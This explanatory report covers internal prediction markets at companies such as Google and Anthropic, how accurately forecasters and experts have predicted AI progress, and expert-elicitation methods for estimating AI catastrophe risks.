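Over the two and a half years of Google data, the optimism in prices essentially disappeared, and so did a tendency to overreact to new information, which Ford's sales markets had also shown. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found two reasons: traders learned from experience, and those who had done badly were more likely to stop trading. Google's experienced traders were more likely to bet against these errors, and people with good past results went on to earn more. Ford switched its feature markets to a different format after two weeks, so nobody knows whether they would have improved too.

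Google's markets improved as the same people saw more questions settle. More trading within a single market did not reduce optimism, which was negligible in the first ten trades but about 16 points between the 100th and the 200th.

The improvement also didn't last. Dan Schwarz launched a second market at Google in 2020, fifteen years after the first opened. He writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) that he found the same optimism there, and a new group of traders had to learn to correct for it.

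### Neighbours who agree

Google's staff tended to make the same bets as the people sitting near them. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be a buyer. People on different floors of one building agreed no more than people in different cities. Working relationships and sharing a manager mattered less, and friendship had little effect.

Cowgill and colleagues tested whether sitting together led Google traders to bet alike, or whether similar people had chosen to sit together. They could do this because Google moved its US employees about once every 90 days. Traders' bets matched those of their current neighbours and of people they had sat near three months earlier, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. So sitting together seems to have caused the agreement.

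An internal market can therefore reflect far fewer independent opinions than it has traders. Cowgill and colleagues report that pricing errors in Google's prediction markets shrank over time, but they don't report a similar decline in the influence of neighbours. An organiser can respond by recruiting traders from different floors, offices and teams.

### Why companies closed or ignored them

Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) reported the findings from Google, Ford and Koch. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson replied that whether the markets worked depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued them.

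Google's first market, Prophit, closed for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. According to Schwarz, about 20% of employees placed bets in its first three years, but the team saw the internal version as a test for a public product. Most online gambling was illegal in the United States, so Google lobbied a federal regulator for permission to launch the public version. After the financial crisis, policymakers in Washington lost interest in loosening financial rules. Google's managers stopped providing engineers, and the last markets paid out in 2011. Bo Cowgill, one of Prophit's founders, later wrote that the team should have treated the internal market "as a product in its own right".

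Schwarz tried to do that with the second market, Gleangen. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, but getting managers to use the prices was harder. He offered forecasts to the teams that decide how much computing equipment, power and land Google buys for its data centres, where a mistake could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that the market would be more accurate. But hundreds of people used the existing forecasts, and the managers cared more about being able to explain and adjust them. The existing forecasting process also helped settle which parts of Google got scarce computing power, and a market price would have interfered with that.

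Managers can also dislike how widely a market shares information. Schwarz built a prototype at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, to forecast safety measures. A vice-president said it would help communicate those measures across the company, then objected that his division was trying to restrict that information.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it predicted trouble with a project. One of the projects became a well-known disaster. They suggest several reasons:

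- Executives may prefer that nobody has a clear measure of a project's prospects, especially if it is likely to disappoint.
- They may already know about the problem and not want it to spread among staff, whose optimism keeps them working hard.
- A forecast that a major project will fail could count as inside information, which a listed company might have to disclose to shareholders.

Google itself ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

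These markets also take a lot of work. Schwarz wrote, forecast and settled more than a thousand questions in 18 months while doing another job. He agrees with *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) that such a market must cost less than its information is worth, which means that even an accurate forecast wastes money if nobody uses it.

### Markets inside AI developers

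Anthropic has an internal prediction market. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it in 2024 at Manifest, a forecasting conference, and said it had a "focus on decision-makers". The newsletter The Deep View, citing The Information, reported that staff bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. There appear to be no published figures on the market's accuracy, its number of traders or its effect on any decision.

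More is known about Google's use of Gleangen to forecast AI. In 2022, Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a contest with prizes for forecasting technical milestones and when Google would add language models to its products. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Staff who worked closely with language models were much less surprised than management, so some people inside the company had the relevant knowledge. But the contest's questions were about when Google would put such models into Gmail, while executives needed to know what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. Schwarz concluded that forecasts about competitors are easier to use because they don't embarrass anyone inside the company.

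The main argument for an internal market at an AI developer is that its staff know things that outsiders can't easily find out. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released one on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The Information reported suspicions that some such bettors work at the companies they bet on. It also reported that more companies are extending their confidentiality rules to prediction markets. In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer over bets that allegedly used confidential company data, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. A play-money market inside the company lets staff share what they know without breaking these rules.

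Employees' optimism could bias safety forecasts in either direction. Google's results suggest that a developer's staff would be too confident that safeguards will be ready on time, which is dangerous if a release depends on that forecast. The bias is harder to predict when the question is whether the next model will reach a capability threshold. Staff who expect fast progress may overestimate the model, while those who want to release it may underestimate it because crossing the threshold would bring extra requirements.

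In March 2025, Anthropic officially forecast that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that many employees may disagree. A market among employees could reveal any such disagreement, provided they are willing to bet against their chief executive's public view.

Owning shares in their company may also bias employees who trade in its prediction market. Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter, and an employee of an AI developer may own shares worth far more than that. This could tempt some employees to trade in the prediction market to change a decision. Even honest traders may be biased, as Google's were on days when its stock rose. Anthropic has been preparing to list its shares, after which its staff would see a new price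 every trading day.

Staff may also worry that colleagues can identify them. At Hewlett-Packard, traders used ID numbers instead of names, but everyone could see which number had made each trade. If only a dozen people have tested an unreleased model, a large bet that it is dangerous could be easy to trace to the person who made it. Hiding all trades would protect staff, but it would also remove the public recognition that was the only reward at Koch. A company could pay prizes privately and have an outside body hold the trading records.

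Secrecy also limits who can take part. Google opened its market to everyone but left out projects that were too confidential, while Ford and Koch chose their traders. A developer that restricts access to the results of its tests for dangerous abilities would also have to choose its traders, and the few people it could admit probably work together.

An AI developer would find it hardest to reproduce the steady supply of results that made Google's traders better. Google opened 25 to 30 markets each quarter and settled them by the end of the quarter. A developer could match that pace with questions on benchmark scores, deadlines for safeguards and the number of security flaws that testers find. But questions on whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold would settle only a few times a year. The company would also decide the answers itself, so traders might learn to predict its decisions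 without getting better at judging the models.

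## How well have experts and forecasters predicted AI progress?

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress expected it to be slower than it was. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who are selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd also rates *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, as one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario.

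This ranking is rough because company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their statements and because Todd chose which forecasts to include. Several projects have recorded numerical forecasts and checked them later.

### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, so anyone can check a forecast of the best score by a given date. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid the crowd forecasting platform Hypermind for such forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each yearly question.

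Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of maths competition problems, in June 2022, and to pass 50% only in 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

Low pay probably wasn't the main problem. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a small group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four.

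In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second round of forecasts, made in mid-2022, of the best benchmark scores in June 2023. Metaculus, which combines forecasts without betting, did best, Steinhardt's own forecasts were close behind, and Hypermind did worst. In July 2022, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to adjust, but the result of 86.4% still fell far outside their range. Steinhardt ranked the AI experts and superforecasters of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between Metaculus and Hypermind. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

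The AI experts did better than Steinhardt expected. He had judged experts by what they said in informal conversations, and he suspects they do better when they write down exact numbers and have a little money at stake. A quick staff survey with no reward for accuracy is more like the informal conversations.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions about AI on Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had settled by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Their average accuracy score, where higher is better, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar Metaculus questions on all subjects. About 30% of their final forecasts did no better than chance.

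### AI Digest's 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

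| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

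About 40% of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it. Other groups have done far worse. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for 90% ranges on how AI would do in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

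AI Digest also asked about capability thresholds. OpenAI rated the danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

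Three related outcomes are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the mistake about weapons could have affected a safety decision. A model could reach OpenAI's high rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that helping an expert do this was too hard. They also doubted that models could meaningfully help someone with basic training, an error that Epoch AI says biology experts and superforecasters made in another study. A developer that began preparing only when the forecast passed 50% would not have prepared.

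A fourth question, on whether the danger from persuasion would become high, had a median forecast of 40%. It was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%. Part of the rise in scores may come from changes to the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

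The panel missed by even more on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and by Todd's account the best score reached 53% by the end of that month. A reader's comment on the institute's post says the section had only 15 problems at the time. If so, each problem was worth almost seven points, and the forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about two of them. Progress on such a small test can look more dramatic than it is, but the best score still passed the panel's 2030 forecast within two weeks of the survey closing.

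Panellists were also at a disadvantage because they could forecast only from published results. METR rates models by the length of software task they can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that the best result would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April, 13 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for that model. So more than 80% of the rise that experts expected over eight months had already happened when the survey opened, but METR had not yet published the measurement. Anthropic's staff would have had an advantage on this question.

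In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert on the panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems at the time. AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years.

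One event with a 10% probability is weak evidence of bad calibration. Some panellists had also taken into account the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. But many who gave low numbers argued that current AI systems lacked the creativity for such work, or that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years. Both arguments now look weak. Those who gave high numbers often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year to a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI's solution holds up, he was about right on the date, but OpenAI solved the problem before his group did.

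Readers also need to check what a published number measures. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert should have answered 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, but also if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would and a 77% chance that no one would.

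### Did larger groups do better?

The number of forecasters seems to have made little difference.

| Question | Forecasters | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 60 to 70 on Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 22 on Metaculus | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 353 in AI Digest's survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 345 in AI Digest's survey | 62% | 82% |
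| LiveCodeBench Pro score, 2026 | The 339-member expert panel | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Year AI solves a major open maths problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers | 2054 | 2026 |

The largest group's forecasts were the least accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and the AI researchers were forecasting decades ahead. The 22 people on Metaculus may also have updated their forecasts during the year, which AI Digest's respondents could not do.

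Very small markets were erratic. Manifold ran two markets called *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, one with cash prizes and one with play money. When the cash-prize market closed early, in February 2025, its 14 traders had put 74% on a score of 45% or more. At another point before the deadline, the 113 traders in the play-money market had put 73% on a score below 40%. The result was 40.7%. Traders had put 12% on a score between 40% and 45% in the cash-prize market and 9% in the play-money market.

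Adding more forecasters to a group cancels out their individual errors but not the ones they share. The experts on the panel disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, with a quarter of them giving a chance below 30% and another quarter giving one above 81%. Across all the questions where people gave ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to differences between forecasters. But the medians of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were close together, and on the maths question superforecasters and the public gave similar answers too. Choosing people from different professions did not make their errors independent here.

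The errors that forecasters shared may have been the ones Todd describes in his own forecasts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 on the log-odds scale, though it looks small. The same gain from 10% would take a model to about 18%, whereas adding two points would give 12%.

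People who followed AI closely did well in AI Digest's survey. Respondents who thought machines would outperform people at everything by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later. Past success also did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third out of 421 in the survey, but writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that her mid-January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

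Selecting forecasters by their record can still help. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, among AI systems that make forecasts, a team of the ten best did far better than a team of all 274.

### What a late forecast does to a threshold

Suppose that in January 2027 a group forecasts when AI models will be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Its median forecast is January 2030. The necessary safeguards take 12 months to build, so the developer plans to start building them in January 2029. But a model gains the ability in July 2028, 18 months before the median date and six months before the work is due to start.

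If the developer keeps to its plan, the safeguards arrive 18 months after the ability. If its tests detect the ability immediately and it starts work that day, the safeguards are still 12 months late. A developer with no forecast would do equally well by waiting for the same test result. The forecast helps only if its error is shorter than the time needed to build the safeguards. With an error of five months, the developer would be five months late instead of 12.

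The developer would have had to start in July 2027, 30 months before the median date, to be ready on time despite the 18-month error. The 12 months for the safeguards is also a forecast, and it may also be too short, since Google's staff were too optimistic about deadlines. If the work takes 18 months and the developer starts on the original date, the gap grows to two years.

A group's median forecast makes a poor deadline for a developer even if the group has no bias, because the ability will arrive earlier about half the time. A cautious developer might instead set its deadline at the date by which the group sees only a 10% chance that the ability will exist. The table shows how this works when the group's uncertainty follows a bell curve and the correct curve has the same width but lies 18 months earlier.

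| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance of being late if ready by the median date | Chance of being late if ready by the "10%" date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 59% |
| 24 months | 77% | 30% |
| 36 months | 69% | 22% |

A group that admits more uncertainty gives the developer some protection against an unknown bias, but also an earlier deadline. In the bottom row, the safeguards have to be ready almost four years before the median date.

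Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong by more than 18 months. Models passed 50% on MATH about three years earlier than Hypermind's forecasters had expected, and the expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was about five years too late. One-year forecasts have often been closer, but a year may be barely enough time to build the safeguards.

### Forecasts that were too high

People have also expected AI to advance faster than it did, sometimes by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled predictions by prominent figures. All four were too optimistic, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site records the most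 publicized predictions, so it is weak evidence of how often forecasters in general are too optimistic.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that their timing was about right overall. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall result like this. When the article was written, AI could already write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Planned Obsolescence argues that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

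Respondents to AI Digest's survey overestimated, among other results, the SWE-bench Verified score, by seven points, and public concern about AI. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. In Steinhardt's first round, forecasters overestimated one of four benchmark results, on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. They predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. This is one small miss, but it matters for the example above if methods for protecting AI systems tend to improve more slowly than people expect.

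Forecasters who have just underestimated progress may overcorrect. While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. An analyst at Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that the score should clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later partly blamed the error on reading too much into o3.

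*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* acknowledges completely failing to anticipate the jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also explores a scenario in which progress continues at that speed and, by the end of 2026, AI can complete tasks that take a person more than five years. It describes this as unlikely, and Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

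Adding a fixed correction for past errors can make a forecast less accurate, because forecasters may have already adjusted. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for MATH was too low by 1.94 on the log-odds scale. Adding the same amount to AI Digest's median for FrontierMath would have raised it from 40%, which was almost exactly right, to 82%. But models passed 82% on the revised version of the test by September 2026, so a developer that had prepared for the higher figure would have been ready less than nine months early.

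## Can a small panel put a usable number on a catastrophe?

A small panel can give a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is, but nobody can check its estimate the way Steinhardt checked forecasts of benchmark scores. A forecast of an AI catastrophe may never resolve, and there are no past cases to learn from. Forecasters' probabilities for such events often differ by a factor of ten or more.

### How many cases it takes to check a small probability

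Suppose one forecaster says that each new AI model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident and another says 3%. Suppose also that one of them is right and that the accidents are independent. To pick the right forecast with at most a 5% chance of error either way, we would need results for about 520 models. We would expect about five accidents if the true chance is 1% and 16 if it is 3%, so we would accept the higher forecast if there were ten or more. At ten new models a year, collecting these results would take 52 years.

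A shorter test can easily give the wrong forecaster the better score. Over 50 models, the 1% forecaster has the better Brier score if there are no accidents, the two tie if there is one, and the 3% forecaster is ahead if there are two or more. If the true chance is 3%, there is a 22% chance of seeing no accidents in 50 models. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

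### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and scientists often need probabilities for events on which they have little data. One response is to test the experts on other questions from their field and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known version in the 1980s. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe this "classical model", which works as follows:

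1. The organiser writes seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. Studies since 2006 have typically used about ten.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
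3. The organiser calculates each expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
4. The organiser calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.
6. The organiser uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

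The three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the actual shares are *s*₁ to *s*₄ and the expected shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the organiser calculates

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

for *N* seed questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions, with no cutoff applied.

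| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 57% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 2 | 43% |
| C | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.02% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but seven of the ten true values fall outside them, so C has almost no influence. Such overconfidence is common. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 530 experts and found that about three-quarters failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

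To test the weights, Cooke and his co-authors set them using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%. Weighting beat a plain average of the experts' distributions in 42 of 49 studies when judged by the product of the two scores. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, weighting did worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but neither result is bad, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

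Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that weighting won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the sample to 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and recalculated the weights. Cooke objects that removing a question an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight on that same question.

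For a single best guess, asking experts for ranges helps more than weighting the experts by performance. Compared with averaging their middle values, combining their full distributions with equal weights made the typical error 32% smaller, and using performance weights made it 39% smaller. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, but the combined distributions had middle values close to the true answer of 200.

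Performance weighting can also turn a panel into a single forecaster. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, one form of weighting gave the same forecast as the best expert alone. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, a person could get all the weight or none, depending on which three of the 16 seed questions were left out. The best expert may still be better than the average, but when that person has all the weight, nobody else's judgement offsets their mistakes.

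The method works only if people who do well on seed questions also do well on the real one. Researchers can seldom check this, because they use expert panels mainly for questions whose answers they can't observe.

### Nuclear reactors and a volcano

Large engineering studies began to use expert judgement systematically in 1975. That year, the US government's Reactor Safety Study combined equipment failure data with expert estimates and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years, so the estimate implied at most a 2.5% chance that any of them would have had a meltdown.

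One accident is a reason to doubt the estimate but can't prove it wrong. The study was more useful for showing where reactors were vulnerable. It found that small coolant leaks and operator errors accounted for much of the risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US nuclear regulator as a successful user of expert elicitation. That success can hardly mean that accident records have confirmed the probabilities, because severe accidents are too rare.

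On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists used Cooke's method to help officials respond to a volcanic eruption that began in 1995. In June 1997, fast-moving flows of hot gas and rock killed 19 people in an area that the authorities had told residents to leave. A single eruption can't show whether the scientists' probabilities were right, but the volcano stayed active for years, so they could answer similar questions repeatedly and compare their forecasts with what happened. Colson and Cooke report that this has produced plenty of data on the experts' performance. A panel on AI catastrophes has no comparable series of events to check its forecasts against, and no equivalent of the records on pumps and valves.

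### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made their own forecasts and then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged these groups so that the two sides could try to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

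Nobody could score the forecasts of extinction, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. They paid bonuses to those who did this accurately and wrote persuasive arguments. People who predicted others' views well tended to give lower estimates of risk, but they may not have been better at judging the risk itself.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

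| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts' estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

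Part of the disagreement was about how capable AI would become. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when the organisers asked them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The format may also have made persuasion harder. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects, and another had often waited more than a week for a reply. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

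The people on each side may also have shared errors. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was almost a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they were asked for a percentage. One of the institute's staff thought wording had less effect on the tournament's participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability, but the organisers had not tested this.

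By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and sub-questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
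| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were clearly less surprised by AI progress. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and their accuracy across all the settled questions was nearly identical. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. The group medians were much more accurate than typical individuals but did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

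Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the early results give little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. Weighting people by their short-term accuracy, as Cooke's method would here, would favour neither the high nor the low estimates. More questions will settle in 2030, but the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed about what would happen in the short term, so even a complete set of results might not show which group understands the long-term danger better.

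### AI and human-caused epidemics

A narrower question about a nearer date might be easier to answer. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

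Experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A developer using the study would have planned around the 0.3% estimate even though the condition for the 1.5% estimate already held.

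A later survey suggests that the conditional forecast was unreliable. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The participants were different, and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This broader definition made the event more likely, so it can't explain why the estimate was so far below the conditional forecast of 1.5%.

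The answers also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's abilities in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 27% with AI and 12% without it. Virologists did worst, forecasting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters were closest with 16% and 8%.

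Forecasters underestimated AI's score on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory trial. Correcting for the first error would have made the second larger. After learning the trial's results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. The trial used models from summer 2025, so its results may not hold for newer ones.

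### Building an estimate from small steps

The Reactor Safety Study divided a meltdown into smaller failures, and some researchers now do the same for harm from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. Each model calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

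The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. To attack a company with ransomware, for example, criminals have to get into its network, run their software and spread to other machines. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step if the previous one succeeded, and how that chance would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

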